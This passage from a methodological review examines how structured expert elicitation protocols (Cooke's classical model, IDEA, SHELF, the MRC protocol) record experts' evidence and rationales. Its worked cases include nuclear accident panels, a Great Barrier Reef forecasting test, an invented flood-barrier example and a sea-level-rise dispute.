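For scrutability, the report lists the experts and their employers, but it labels their judgements "expert 1", "expert 2" and so on instead of naming who gave them. Anyone may see the numbered judgements and the rationales, but only competent peer reviewers may see which expert gave which judgement. Experts receive their own scores and must approve any further published use of their names.

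Cooke and Goossens arrived at this rule over several years. They argue that if expert judgements are scientific data, other scientists must be able to review them. But experts can have legitimate worries about harassment, legal liability and conflicts of interest. Cooke and Goossens imagine a toxicologist at a drug company who learns that his name will appear beside his numbers and replies, "if you want the company viewpoint, ask the president of the company". Anonymity would let him give his own view instead.

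The objection to this anonymity is that it also weakens accountability. Experts who will never have to defend a number in public may take less care over it, and readers can't check whether a judgement suits the expert's employer. They might know that a company toxicologist sat on the panel but not whether the lowest estimate of toxicity was his. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Expert Elicitation Task Force White Paper* (2013) warns that people affected by a regulation may suspect experts of bias or manipulation, and says transparency is critical for elicitation to be credible in regulatory decisions.

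Scoring provides some accountability without names, because an expert who slants every answer will probably receive less weight. It would not catch someone who answers the seed questions honestly and slants only the others. Analysts can make this harder by not saying which questions are seeds, but the method doesn't require them to. Cooke says in *Building on Foundations* that such gaming would be easy to spot. He also says that in all his applications he and his colleagues suspected only one expert of letting business interests influence the answers, though the public cannot check this.

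Peer reviewers could, if there are enough of them. EPA points out that someone who has served on a panel can't also review its results, so a small field may run short of independent reviewers. The protection for experts also does little for those who worry more about the client than about the public. If a client asked which expert gave the "crazy" assessments, Cooke and Goossens would urge the client to think again but would ultimately reveal the name, since the client owns the data. A rationale can also identify its author, for example by relying on an experiment that only one laboratory has done.

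The rule seems a sensible compromise, because readers of a technical study usually need to follow an argument more than they need to know who made it. To help them do so, each rationale should carry the same number as the judgements it explains, but the rule provides for numbering only the judgements.

### The nuclear accident study

From 1990 to 1999 the European Commission and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (EC-USNRC) ran a joint study of the computer models that predict the consequences of a reactor accident. It had eight expert panels, covering the path of radioactive material from the air to the human body. All the experts wrote rationales explaining how they arrived at their numbers, and the organisers reproduced them in the published reports. Cooke and Goossens give these calibration scores for the combined judgements:

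| Panel | Seed questions | Performance weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispersion in the air | 23 | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| Dry deposition | 14 | 0.52 | 0.001 |
| Wet deposition | 19 | 0.25 | 0.001 |
| Transfer in animals | 8 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Soil and plants | 31 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Internal dose | 55 | 0.85 | 0.11 |
| Early health effects | 15 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| Late health effects | No answers available | – | – |

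The same seed questions were used to set the weights and test the result, which favours the performance weights, but some of the differences are large. On the dispersion panel, no individual scored above 0.13, but the weighted combination scored 0.90. On the early health effects panel, every expert scored 0.0001, and even the equally weighted combination scored 0.07. Combining experts can help because averaging several ranges that are too narrow and centred in different places produces a wider range.

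The dry deposition panel judged how fast radioactive particles settle on surfaces. One expert received all the weight, so the panel's score of 0.52 was that expert's score. When the analysts left that expert out, the score fell to 0.05. Because the panel's result depends on one person's numbers, anyone who uses it has good reason to read that person's rationale closely.

The four experts on soil and plants scored poorly under either weighting. A test with thirty-one questions is severe, but the scores were still only 0.04 and 0.01 when the analysts reduced the effective number of questions to ten. Cooke and Goossens concluded that the seed questions did not establish the desired confidence in the results. They later re-analysed the questions and the experts' data, found no satisfactory explanation, and attributed the failure to the small panel and bad luck.

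A calibration score can show that something is wrong with an expert's assessments without showing what. The soil experts may have relied on unsuitable measurements, misunderstood the questions or given ranges that were too narrow. Cooke and Goossens tend to take poor scores as a sign that people are unused to expressing uncertainty as probabilities, not that they lack knowledge of their subject. A rationale lets a reader check the expert's argument for a bad source or a faulty step. But an argument can look sound and still lead to a range that is far too narrow, which a reader would probably miss without the seed questions.

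The panel on late health effects had only the second kind of check. Its seed questions were about a follow-up of the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki not due to be published until 2001, so the analysts had no scores and gave all eight experts equal weight. For high doses received quickly, the combined median was about 10 cancer deaths per 100 people for each gray, the unit of absorbed radiation, with a 90% range of about 3.5 to 28.5. Four existing estimates lay between about 5 and 12. The panel's range could have been wide because the experts knew how little anyone understood, or because one or two of them held extreme views. At the time, a reader could investigate that only by comparing the individual judgements and reading the arguments for them.

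Cooke and Goossens say that analysts who can find no suitable seed questions should give up on rational consensus and settle for surveying expert opinion or representing the interests involved equally. They expect this to be rare, because a field with real expertise must have relevant measurements. Without seed questions, the classical model provides no empirical control, and people can inspect only the experts' arguments.

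## What does the IDEA protocol ask for?

When nobody can score the experts, only their arguments can be checked. The IDEA protocol has the experts do some of that checking by discussing one another's private estimates before revising their own.

The protocol grew out of requests from the Australian Government for help with biosecurity decisions. Its developers later tested the whole procedure in a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency launched in 2011. The fullest instructions come from Hemming, Burgman and colleagues (2017), in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*. They wrote mainly for conservation scientists, who often can't afford to bring experts together, so most of the exercise can be done by email.

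### From first estimates to an average

The organisers recruit about 10 to 20 people with varied backgrounds. The main requirement is that they understand the questions, because age, publications and colleagues' recommendations are poor guides to who will judge well. The organisers explain the procedure at an introductory meeting, usually a teleconference. Participants must not discuss the questions with one another yet, but they can consult anyone else and any source. They have about two weeks to send in their first estimates.

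The analyst plots the answers under codenames, next to the group's average, and sends everyone the graphs with any comments participants made. The facilitator then picks out contrasting answers and asks what could make the true value high or low. Participants use the discussion to clear up misread questions, share evidence and test one another's reasoning, but they don't have to agree. Hemming and colleagues allow discussion by email but warn that some conversations may then never reach a conclusion.

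After the participants give their second private estimates, the analyst usually takes separate simple means of their lower bounds, best guesses and upper bounds. The analyst can also weight participants by performance, as in Cooke's model. The participants review and sign off the results, and the published output should include each person's second estimate as well as the average.

Readers need those individual estimates because an average of ranges can hide a disagreement. If one expert's range is 0 to 2 and another's is 8 to 10, the averaged range is 4 to 6, which neither expert considers likely to contain the answer. In the slides for *The IDEA Protocol and performance weighting for expert elicitation*, Hemming concludes that averaging this way produces overconfident ranges. She cites work by Colson and Cooke in which the averaged ranges were statistically accurate in only 18 of 33 studies.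 Averaging the experts' full probability distributions would preserve both possibilities in the example, but the standard IDEA questions don't produce them.

### The four-step question

To estimate a quantity, each participant gives four numbers in this order:

1. The lowest plausible value.
2. The highest plausible value.
3. A best guess.
4. Their confidence, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lies between the first two numbers.

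In the IDEA protocol, participants give their lower and upper limits first, as in SHELF. They choose their own confidence level, whereas experts using Cooke's method give values for fixed probabilities.

One question in the guide is about crown-of-thorns starfish, which eat coral. Participants estimated how many a survey of Rib Reef, on the Great Barrier Reef, would find per two-minute tow, in which a boat pulls an observer over the reef. Suppose someone answers 0.1, 0.5 and 0.2, with 50% confidence. A colleague may have given a range with 90% confidence, so the analyst converts both to a common level, typically 80%, before plotting them. With lowest value L, highest value U, best guess B, stated confidence C and common level S, the new limits are

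lower = B − (B − L) × S/C,

upper = B + (U − B) × S/C.

Here S/C is 80/50 = 1.6. The lower limit becomes 0.2 − 0.1 × 1.6 = 0.04 and the upper limit 0.2 + 0.3 × 1.6 = 0.68. If the formula gives an impossible limit, such as a negative number of starfish, the analyst replaces it with the nearest possible value.

Participants often ask why they have to state a confidence level that the analyst then changes. Hemming and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Speirs-Bridge and colleagues, who found that people were less overconfident when they chose the level themselves. The conversion is approximate. If someone's uncertainty follows a normal curve, stretching a 50% range by a factor of 1.6 gives a range of about 72%, not 80%. In the second round, participants can correct any converted limits that don't reflect what they believe.

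The protocol also doesn't define "best guess". One expert could give a median and another the most likely value, and these can differ a lot for a quantity that is usually small but occasionally huge. Analysts who want to fit a probability distribution have to decide what the best guess means. Hemming and colleagues suggest telling the experts about such assumptions before they answer.

For the probability of a one-off event, participants give only a lowest, highest and best probability. They skip the fourth step because it would require them to state how confident they were in their own degree of belief. Hanea and colleagues acknowledge that critics say the bounds on such a probability have no clear meaning. They still recommend asking for bounds because this makes people think about how they could be wrong. They would use only the best estimate in later calculations. They call the idea that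 giving bounds improves the best estimate sensible but insufficiently tested.

### What participants have to write

In the main text of their guide, Hemming and colleagues require numbers in both rounds but do not require written reasons. The analyst circulates comments and "additional information submitted by experts", which suggests that they expect participants to offer some. They also want the organisers to document all steps and results. In her slides, Hemming lists rationales as an "additional benefit". In *Who to Trust?* (2018), Hemming and Burgman write that documented reasoning justifies the numbers, exposes remaining ambiguities in the questions, and helps researchers decide what data to collect next.

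Later descriptions are stricter. Courtney Jones, Geange and colleagues (2023), in *IDEAcology*, summarise the protocol as asking for a private estimate "and accompanying rationale". IDEAcology is a web platform, free in its standard version, that they built to run the protocol, and it goes further than the guide:

| | Practical guide | IDEAcology |
|---|---|---|
| First estimate | Required | Required, with the limits before the best guess |
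| Reasons for the first estimate | Circulated if participants offer them | The platform prompts for them |
| Sources | Circulated if participants send them | Participants can upload them for the others to read |
| Second estimate | Required | Participants re-enter every number, even if it hasn't changed |
| Reasons for the second estimate | No instruction | Required, whether or not the numbers changed |

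IDEAcology stores participants' estimates and reasons, and organisers can download both as a spreadsheet. The spreadsheet identifies each participant by a number instead of a name and shows their reasons with their estimates, so a reader can match an argument to the estimate it supports. SHELF's form doesn't ensure this, and Cooke's rule on numbering doesn't cover it.

However, people can fill in a required box without writing anything useful. The discussion may also leave little record, because it can take place in person or on a video call, and Courtney Jones and colleagues don't mention keeping a transcript. If someone changes their estimate because of another participant's remark, the file will show that only if they say so in their second set of reasons.

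### The Great Barrier Reef study

The starfish question comes from a test of the protocol that Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) describe in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*. In March 2016, 76 people gave first estimates of 14 quantities that monitoring programmes would soon measure on and around the reef. These included the catch of coral trout, the flow of the Burdekin River and the number of days the water would be warmer than 28°C. The researchers randomly assigned the participants to eight groups of nine or ten and ran everything after the opening teleconference by email. Eighteen withdrew before the second round, leaving 58. The researchers scored 13 of the questions, because the one on stranded turtles could not be scored after the data collection method changed.

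Between rounds, each group received its graphs and comments, and the facilitator circulated new comments daily for the next ten days. The published examples concern the starfish question. One participant noted that the previous year's count was 0.05 per tow and that the starfish were moving south, and expected at most a tenfold increase. Another had answered 60, apparently confusing the number of starfish with the percentage of coral cover, and changed this to 0.6. A third had placed Rib Reef too close to Innisfail, and lowered their best guess to 4. The survey later found 0.14 starfish per tow.

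A reader can follow how those three people arrived at their numbers. But a fourth participant wrote only that the estimate was based on data from the link provided, and a fifth commented on possible bias in the survey method without explaining any number. The researchers collected reasons, but the quality of those reasons varied by participant.

To measure accuracy, the researchers rescaled each question so that the lowest best guess anyone gave became 0 and the highest became 1. With rescaled true values x and best guesses b, a participant's score is the average over all questions of

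|log₁₀((x + 1)/(b + 1))|,

so 0 is perfect and about 0.3 is the worst possible. They also counted how often the true value fell inside the 80% ranges.

| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy score of the median individual | 0.042 | 0.035 |
| Accuracy score of the median group | 0.031 | 0.027 |
| True values inside the median group's 80% ranges | 69% | 77% |

Of the 44 people who changed at least one best guess, 36 became more accurate overall and the other eight became less accurate. Six of the eight groups improved. The gain in the last row amounts to one more correct range out of 13. Pooling the answers helped more than the second round did, since the median group was more accurate in the first round than the median individual was in the second. The average of all 58 participants' answers was no more accurate than that of a typical group of five to nine.

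When a group's best guess moved, it moved closer to the truth only about half the time (52%), so much of the groups' improvement may have come from a few large corrections. In an example from Hemming and colleagues' guide, one group's average answer to the starfish question fell from 10.16 to 0.32, but all but one of its best guesses were already 0.5 or lower in the first round. Almost all of the change came from correcting that one answer, and the group's first-round median would have been at most 0.5. Finding such mistakes is useful, but it doesn't show that the discussion improved anyone's understanding of starfish.

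The accuracy score is also hard to interpret when one answer is extreme. If the best guesses on the starfish question ran from 0 to 60, a guess of 4 would score 0.027, the same as the median group's score in the second round, even though 4 is nearly thirty times the true figure.

Hemming and colleagues had no control group, so they can't rule out that participants would have improved just by rechecking their answers. Between rounds, participants also had more time to learn about conditions on the reef, and the facilitator clarified two ambiguous questions. The study shows that estimates improved under the protocol, but it can't isolate the effect of exchanging reasons, which other experiments have tried to measure.

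### When should experts see the evidence?

*Developing a reference protocol for structured expert elicitation in health-care decision-making* (Bojke, Soares, Claxton and colleagues, 2021) includes a review of 16 sets of elicitation guidelines. In a supplement, *Review of SEE guidelines*, Bojke and colleagues list both SHELF and IDEA among the guidelines that recommend giving experts background information. They note in a footnote that under IDEA, experts receive it between the rounds, not before the first estimate.

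In their guide, Hemming and colleagues recommend holding back background information until the discussion, so that participants first rely on their own reasoning and sources. Participants can still look up the same data themselves. Practice also varies. In the reef study, the researchers included some public data on past conditions with the first-round questions where they thought it necessary for clarity, and IDEAcology lets organisers share baseline information from the start. Readers therefore have to check the particular study to find out what evidence lay behind a first-round estimate.

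If H is the event, D the dossier and K everything else an expert knows, a SHELF expert's first judgement is P(H|D, K). If the organisers follow the guide, an IDEA expert's first judgement is P(H|K), and the second also reflects D and the discussion. IDEA therefore records what the experts thought before they saw any evidence the organisers had chosen, and SHELF does not.

Holding the dossier back also avoids giving everyone the same anchor. Averaging works best when experts make different mistakes. If n experts each have a typical error σ, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the typical error of their average is

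σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

For eight experts whose errors are unrelated, this is 0.35σ. If a figure in the dossier shifts all their estimates in the same direction and raises the correlation to 0.5, it is 0.75σ. The dossier would then have to cut each expert's own error by more than half to compensate. The real difference is probably smaller, because experts in one field have usually read much of the same literature anyway.

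Hemming and colleagues suspected that the data in their first-round questions anchored participants. Some participants' comments suggested that they had simply extended the past trend. This was reasonable for most of the questions but would fail if conditions changed sharply.

The same study also provides evidence for SHELF's order. Participants estimated how many of a set of southern reefs would show coral bleaching. Bleaching began to appear in the news towards the end of the first round and was reported almost daily by the end of the discussion. Participants typically raised their estimates, though many of the reports were about the warmer northern reefs. Hemming and colleagues see some sign of availability bias here, which a dossier is meant to reduce. Giving everyone past bleaching records for the southern reefs at the start might have helped them judge how much the news mattered.

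A late dossier may also have too little influence. The median participant changed only three of 13 best guesses in the second round, and the researchers thought people were anchoring on their own first answers. Experts who commit to a number before reading the dossier could do the same. IDEA's order would then replace one shared anchor with many private ones. This is better for the average because the private anchors differ, but it doesn't help an individual expert whose first estimate was poor.

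Hemming and colleagues did not test the two orders against each other, so the choice has to depend on the evidence available. SHELF's order makes more sense when the key data are unpublished or scattered, as with a company's drug trial, because a first estimate made without them would be of little use. IDEA's order suits questions on which experts can find good public data for themselves and have a couple of weeks to do it. Organisers could also collect private estimates before experts see the dossier, after they read it and after the discussion. This would show how much the dossier and the discussion each changed experts' minds, but it would take more of their time, and almost a quarter of the reef participants dropped out after one round.

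## How binding are these requirements, and are they met?

Nobody enforces SHELF, the classical model or IDEA, so a team can cite one of them, change or skip some of its steps and still publish. Whether readers see the evidence and rationales depends on how strict the guidance is about including them, and on whether anyone with power over the project insists on it.

### What 16 guidelines recommend

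Bojke and colleagues reviewed elicitation guidelines to prepare their own protocol for British health care. They searched two databases for English-language documents published from 1990 to 2018. A document had to deal with explicitly probabilistic judgements and give advice on more than one stage of an elicitation. Where the same people had published similar advice several times, the reviewers kept one version. That left 16 guidelines, five general and 11 for particular fields such as food safety and insurance.

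The reviewers filled in a template for each guideline, covering the stages from the choice of quantities to the final documentation. They then coded each practice as something the guideline recommends, offers as a choice or advises against. Seven guidelines explicitly recommend collecting experts' reasons. Eight others, including SHELF, the classical model and IDEA, do not discuss this explicitly, but the reviewers thought they implied it and needed an extra category for them. The last, a 2001 guide by Meyer and Booker, leaves it open.

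In the main text of their report, Bojke and colleagues combine the first two groups and write that 15 guidelines "all recommend collecting rationales". The share of guidelines that recommend rationales is therefore 44% or 94%, depending on whether implied recommendations count. The supplement, *Review of SEE guidelines*, does not explain how the reviewers decided that a guideline implied a recommendation. The lower figure is a better guide to what an organiser has to do, because a team can easily overlook a recommendation that its guideline never states.

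The supplement also lists what each guideline wants in the final documentation:

| Practice | Guidelines that recommend it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| *During the exercise* | |
| Give experts relevant background information | 7 |
| Collect experts' reasons | 7 explicitly, 8 by implication |
| *In the final documentation* | |
| Combined judgements | 10 |
| An account of the procedure | 9 |
| Individual experts' responses | 5 |
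| Experts' reasons | 2 |
| Evidence about the quantities | 1 |
| The questions | 1 |
| Definitions and assumptions | 1 |

Documentation is the only part of an elicitation that all 16 guidelines discuss, but few of them recommend recording the information needed to explain an estimate. Seven recommend giving experts background information (for IDEA, between the rounds), but only one recommends documenting the evidence afterwards.

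In the method Stan Kaplan described in 1992, experts discuss the evidence without giving any probabilities, and the facilitator then proposes a distribution to fit what they said. There are no individual numbers to report, so a reader could hardly assess the result without the evidence. Kaplan's is one of the two guidelines that call for experts' reasons in the documentation. The other, a 2016 guideline for actuaries, also calls for decision makers to record how they used the experts' judgements.

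According to the guidelines, rationales record assumptions, help decision makers understand what an answer rests on, let analysts check whether an expert's answers are consistent with one another, and help with peer review and later updating. An analyst can check consistency privately, but outside reviewers and anyone who updates the estimate years later need access to the rationales. If organisers follow a guideline that covers collecting rationales but not reporting them, these people may not get them.

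These counts are rough because the reviewers coded each protocol mainly from a single document. For SHELF they used a 2018 book chapter and did not credit the protocol with documenting the evidence, although its elicitation record has a box for this. For the classical model they used a seven-page article from 2000, but in a longer guide Cooke and Goossens tell experts to bring a draft rationale to the session. The reviewers left the classical model out of the documentation counts because it lets each project decide what to report. The table therefore undercounts the protocols that call for a record of the evidence by at least one, and the classical model calls for reasons more directly than "implied" suggests.

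The counts also weight every guideline equally, however many studies follow it. Some guidelines have little formal authority. The 2009 version of the EPA white paper, which the reviewers coded, was a draft for public comment and carried a notice that it should not be treated as final. People have still cited it widely and used it as guidance.

### The nuclear guidelines

Two of the 16 guidelines come from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. NUREG-1563, from 1996, is a staff position on using expert elicitation in the disposal of high-level radioactive waste. The other, from 1997, deals with earthquake hazards and is known as SSHAC, after the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee that wrote it. *Review of SEE guidelines* codes them as follows:

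| | NUREG-1563 | SSHAC |
|---|---|---|
| Background information for experts | Recommended | Recommended |
| Collecting experts' reasons | Recommended | Implied |
| Individual responses in the documentation | Recommended | Recommended |
| Account of the procedure in the documentation | Recommended | Recommended |
| Definitions and assumptions in the documentation | Recommended | – |
| Combined judgements in the documentation | – | Recommended |
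| Reasons or evidence in the documentation | – | – |
| External peer review | – | Recommended |

NUREG-1563 is the only one of the 16 that the reviewers list as requiring experts to address conflicting information. This is a stricter requirement than writing a rationale. An expert who estimates a low corrosion rate could write a good rationale using only the studies that support it. If they must also address the studies that found a high rate, readers can see whether they knew about those studies and why they discounted them.

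SSHAC gives the analysts unusual freedom to decide how to combine the judgements while the elicitation is under way, depending on how it is going. SSHAC treats agreement among the experts as the best outcome, but the analysts can instead use equal weights, set weights themselves or supply a distribution that they think captures the discussion. The analysts' reasons can then affect the result as much as the experts' reasons do, so the written account of the procedure is more important and external reviewers have more to check.

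Licensing plausibly explains this attention to procedure. An applicant for a nuclear licence has to persuade a regulator that its safety analysis is sound, and opponents may contest the decision. If the analysis depends on experts' judgements, the regulator needs to know who made each judgement and which definitions they used. Both documents are guidance, but an applicant who ignores guidance from the licensing body takes a risk that a university research team doesn't.

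The coding gives less support to the idea that nuclear guidelines are stricter about publishing reasons. It lists neither document as recommending that reasons or evidence go in the final documentation. This is hard to accept for NUREG-1563, since a regulator that wants experts' reasons collected presumably wants to read them. The reviewers may have found no separate instruction to report them, or may have missed one. The coding does show that both documents recommend putting each expert's responses on record, which only three of the other 14 guidelines do.

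### Newer guidance for health care

Bojke and colleagues turned their review into a reference protocol for national decisions about medicines and other health technologies. It is usually called the Medical Research Council (MRC) protocol, after one of its funders. At least five experts give their judgements individually, face to face where possible, and the analyst averages their distributions with equal weights.

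Transparency, the first of the nine principles behind the protocol, states that experts' rationales "should be collected" and that all methodological choices "must be documented and justified". The wording is weaker for rationales than for the organisers' choices of method. The protocol also calls for collecting the rationales after the elicitation. An expert who explains a number afterwards may give a reason that had little to do with choosing it, and readers couldn't tell from the text.

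Bojke and colleagues acknowledge that averaging the experts' distributions cannot take their reasons into account. If one of five experts has misread a trial, that expert's distribution still gets a fifth of the weight. But the reasons can show why the experts differ. One doctor may have expected worse survival than another because their own patients were sicker, and Bojke and colleagues note that in such cases it may be wrong to combine the judgements at all. They think experts give more detailed reasons in one-to-one interviews. For remote exercises, they suggest prompts such as multiple-choice questions.

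The MRC protocol's summary table has no entry for an evidence dossier. Bojke and colleagues say that organisers typically use a list of relevant information only in group processes or to bring experts to a similar level of knowledge. They also mention background evidence as one possible way to reduce bias. A study could therefore follow the protocol without giving its experts a dossier.

Bojke and colleagues observe that journal word limits often leave too little room for the details of an elicitation, so they want a separate appendix that documents all aspects of design, conduct and analysis. If that is too much, they point to a 16-item checklist by Iglesias and colleagues as a possible minimum. None of this is directly binding. Bojke and colleagues describe the protocol as a framework from which decision makers can build their own, and ask those who depart from it to justify doing so.

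The University of York, where several of them work, also offers free templates based on the protocol, called Structured Expert Elicitation Resources (STEER). They include training slides and adaptable questionnaires in Excel and R. Experts enter their judgements, read feedback on what those judgements imply and then type their reasons into a box, so an organiser who uses the templates unchanged will collect reasons from anyone who fills it in. The templates provide less help with the evidence. The Excel version has a sheet for background information, but it starts blank and the organisers decide what to put on it.

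Soares and colleagues wrote their 2024 report for a task force of ISPOR, a professional society for health economics and outcomes research. Soares, Colson and Bojke worked on both this report and the MRC protocol, so the two are not independent. The task force compared SHELF, the classical model, IDEA, the MRC protocol and a version of Delphi. It made no specific recommendations about practice because it considered the topic too new.

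The task force lists compiling the existing evidence as an element of an elicitation, along with rationales, which organisers should "collect, record, and possibly share". Its firmest request is that analysts justify their methods and report them transparently. It says that all five protocols require transparent reporting, but that studies often fail to provide it.

Soares and colleagues' report inconsistently lists capturing rationales as a strength of IDEA and failing to capture them as a weakness. Both can be true of different studies, since the original guide and the IDEAcology platform differ on this point. Soares and colleagues also say that studies using the classical model typically report rationales alongside the numbers, which is more generous than Cooke and Goossens's own "sometimes published".

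### What published studies report

Cadham and colleagues, cited by Soares and colleagues, reviewed health modelling studies up to June 2021. They found 40 that used structured elicitation and 112 whose methods were informal or indeterminate, so only about a quarter were clearly structured. They also judged that poor reporting made the studies difficult to compare. The review of 25 company submissions to NICE had similar results. Neither finding shows how many studies published their evidence or reasons.

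*Structured expert elicitation for long-term survival outcomes in health technology assessment*, by Forsyth and three co-authors (2025), comes closest to such a count. It expands the review in Technical Support Document 26. The team screened 353 articles and 107 NICE appraisals, and found structured elicitation of long-term survival in six studies, published from 2019 to 2023, and four cancer appraisals from October 2023 to October 2024. They graded the reporting of each component as complete, partial or absent. They didn't ask the original investigators for missing details, because they wanted to know what an ordinary reader could find out.

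| | Six published studies | Four NICE appraisals |
|---|---|---|
| Gave experts a dossier or reading material | Four say so | All four appear to have done so |
| Made the evidence public | One published its dossier | Two described the contents in general terms |
| Recorded experts' reasons | Two | Two, and possibly a third |
| Trained experts in probability | Three | One |
| Declared experts' conflicts of interest | None | Two collected declarations but did not publish them |

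Five of the six studies started from SHELF, including both that don't mention a dossier. The omission is striking because much of a SHELF workshop depends on the dossier, but the investigators may have prepared one and not mentioned it. All five also used considerably modified versions of SHELF, and the experts don't appear to have met face to face in any of the six studies.

The two studies that recorded reasons share several authors, so they may reflect the habits of one team. In one, Ayers and colleagues asked the experts which sources they mainly relied on, and noted points of disagreement at the consensus meeting. That would give a reader some idea of the basis for each judgement, even without a full written argument.

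The contents of a dossier also matter. Willigers and colleagues included possible projections of the survival curve in theirs, which Technical Support Document 26 now advises against, and acknowledged that these could have biased the experts' first judgements. They also hadn't searched systematically for the evidence, whereas the company behind the pembrolizumab appraisal had. Readers know about both weaknesses only because Willigers and colleagues disclosed them.

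The pembrolizumab appraisal used STEER, and the experts' written reasons helped explain why they disagreed, but the appendix containing those reasons is not public. The same seems to be true of an appraisal of a multiple myeloma treatment. NICE's committees may therefore have seen much more than the public can, and Forsyth could assess only the public documents. All four treatments received positive guidance, so gaps in the public record did not prevent approval.

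Ten elicitations are too few to support general percentages. Two of the six published studies included reasons. If those six were a random sample from a larger literature, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 78%. The six also cover only survival predictions, five in cancer and one in kidney disease. The team graded how studies combined their experts' judgements, but their checklist had no item for whether the individual judgements were published. There seems to be no large audit, in any field, of how often elicitations publish the evidence, the individual judgements and the reasons together.

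## What can an outsider check with these records?

Outsiders need different records for different checks, so a study that publishes only some of them may allow one check and rule out another. Bojke, Soares and colleagues (2022), in *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making*, argue that transparent reporting lets other people assess an elicitation and use its judgements in their own analyses. Those people may want to do any of four things:

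| Task | Records needed |
|---|---|
| Recompute the combined result | Every expert's judgement, and the formula |
| Trace a judgement to its evidence | The dossier and that expert's rationale |
| Find an error, such as a misread question, a missed study or one source counted twice | The rationale, with the dossier for comparison |
| Revise the estimate when a source is overturned | Rationales that name the sources behind each judgement |

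The records needed for the first task also depend on the protocol. For an IDEA study, the outsider needs the experts' original ranges and stated confidence, because the analyst converts them before averaging. For the classical model, the outsider also needs the answers to the seed questions, the true values and the calibration cut-off. Nobody can recompute a SHELF group's judgement, since no formula connects it to the experts' private judgements. An outsider can only refit the curve to the probabilities the panel agreed on.

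### An invented example

Suppose a town asks five experts for the probability that its flood barrier will fail to close at least once in the next ten years. (The town, the experts and all the figures are invented.) The barrier has to close about once a year. The dossier contains the operator's log of test closures, a consultant's report on failures at similar barriers, and a journal article on the same subject. The organisers publish an equally weighted average of 20%, along with these judgements and reasons:

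| Expert | Probability | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | Test log, adjusted down because the operator has replaced the motors |
| B | 25% | Consultant's report |
| C | 30% | Consultant's report, confirmed by the journal article |
| D | 3% | Test log: 6 failures in 200 closures, and one closure a year |
| E | 22% | Test log, adjusted down because the operator has retrained its staff |

An outsider can easily recompute the result, (20 + 25 + 30 + 3 + 22)/5 = 20, and confirm that the organisers' arithmetic is correct, although their answer is still wrong.

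To see why, the outsider has to trace the judgements to the evidence. The log records 6 failures in 200 closures, a rate of 3%. If failures are independent, the probability of at least one in ten closures is 1 − 0.97¹⁰ = 26%. A and E seem to have started near that figure and lowered their estimates. An outsider who doubts that new motors make much difference can identify A's judgement as the one to dispute.

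D used the same log and the same 3% but stopped at one year, so D answered a different question. From the numbers alone, an outsider could see that D disagreed with everyone else but not whether D had made a mistake or knew something the others didn't. The organisers ask D, who confirms the mistake and changes the answer to 26%. The average rises to (20 + 25 + 30 + 26 + 22)/5 = 24.6%. In a panel of 12, the same mistake would have shifted the average by about 2 percentage points instead of 4.6. Hanea and colleagues report that groups of fewer than five are sensitive to outliers.

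C's mistake is harder to spot because an estimate of 30% doesn't look odd. C counted one source as two, since the journal article uses the consultant's data. An outsider can find this by comparing C's rationale with the dossier, but can't correct the estimate because C didn't say how much the article had added. An outsider can also check for a missed study if they know of one, such as an inspection report from before the evidence cut-off. They can look for it in the dossier and the rationales and, if it isn't there, ask whether anyone considered it.

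A year later, the operator discovers that three of the six failures in the log were faulty sensor readings. The rationales show that A, D and E relied on the log and that B and C did not. Anyone can redo D's simple calculation, which now gives a lower rate of 1.5% per closure and a lower ten-year probability of 14%. A and E didn't quantify their adjustments, so the organisers have to ask them for new answers. If all five had written "based on the evidence provided", the organisers would have had to go back to the whole panel.

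### The ice-sheet dispute

In a real dispute about sea level, critics struggled even with the first task. Bamber and Aspinall (2013), in *An expert judgement assessment of future sea level rise*, used the classical model to estimate how much melting ice sheets would raise the sea by 2100. They invited 26 experts to a survey in 2010 and repeated it in 2012, and 13 people completed both rounds. Bamber and Aspinall set the weights with four seed questions and acknowledged that more would have been better. (Cooke and Goossens recommend at least ten.)

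The experts gave 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for how fast each of three ice sheets would be raising sea level in 2100, in millimetres a year. Nobody asked them to estimate the headline result, the total rise from 2010 to 2100. Bamber and Aspinall calculated it by fitting a curve to the pooled quantiles for each ice sheet, adding the three contributions using assumed correlations between them, and assuming that the total rate would climb in a straight line from 0.9 mm a year in 2010. Their median was 29 cm, with a 95% quantile of 84 cm.

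A reader can check the last step with a calculator. The median rate in 2100 was 5.4 mm a year, so the total over 90 years is (0.9 + 5.4)/2 × 90 = 284 mm. The same calculation gives 833 mm for the 95% quantile of 17.6 mm a year. Both are within about a centimetre of the published results.

The curve fitting is much harder to check. In *How to interpret expert judgment assessments of 21st century sea-level rise*, De Vries and van de Wal (2015) started from the same pooled quantiles and followed the same steps. They got the same median and a similar 5% quantile, but their 95% quantile was 117 cm instead of 84 cm. They attributed the difference to a single number, the lowest value the curve allows.

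Bamber and Aspinall had used lognormal curves, which have a long upper tail and a lowest possible value, τ. If the pooled 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles are L, M and U, the curve passes through all three only when

(M − τ)² = (L − τ)(U − τ),

which gives

τ = (LU − M²)/(L + U − 2M).

For West Antarctica, L = 0.19, M = 1.56 and U = 16.94, so τ is about 0.06 mm a year. The choice of τ affects the top of the curve more than the bottom, but nobody had asked the experts for a lowest possible value. When de Vries and van de Wal set τ to −3 for all three ice sheets and accepted a looser fit, the 95% quantile for the total rise fell to 70 cm. They concluded that any value between 70 and 120 cm was consistent with the experts' answers.

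Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke (2016) replied in *A commentary on "how to interpret expert judgment assessments"* that their software had fitted the curves without any outside decision about τ, but this does not show which τ the software used. In their 2013 article, Bamber and Aspinall report a pooled 95% quantile for West Antarctica of 16.9 mm a year, but a fitted distribution with only a 5% chance of exceeding 11 mm a year. The fitted curve therefore seems to have had a thinner upper tail than the judgement it was meant to represent, which probably explains at least part of the gap between 84 and 117 cm.

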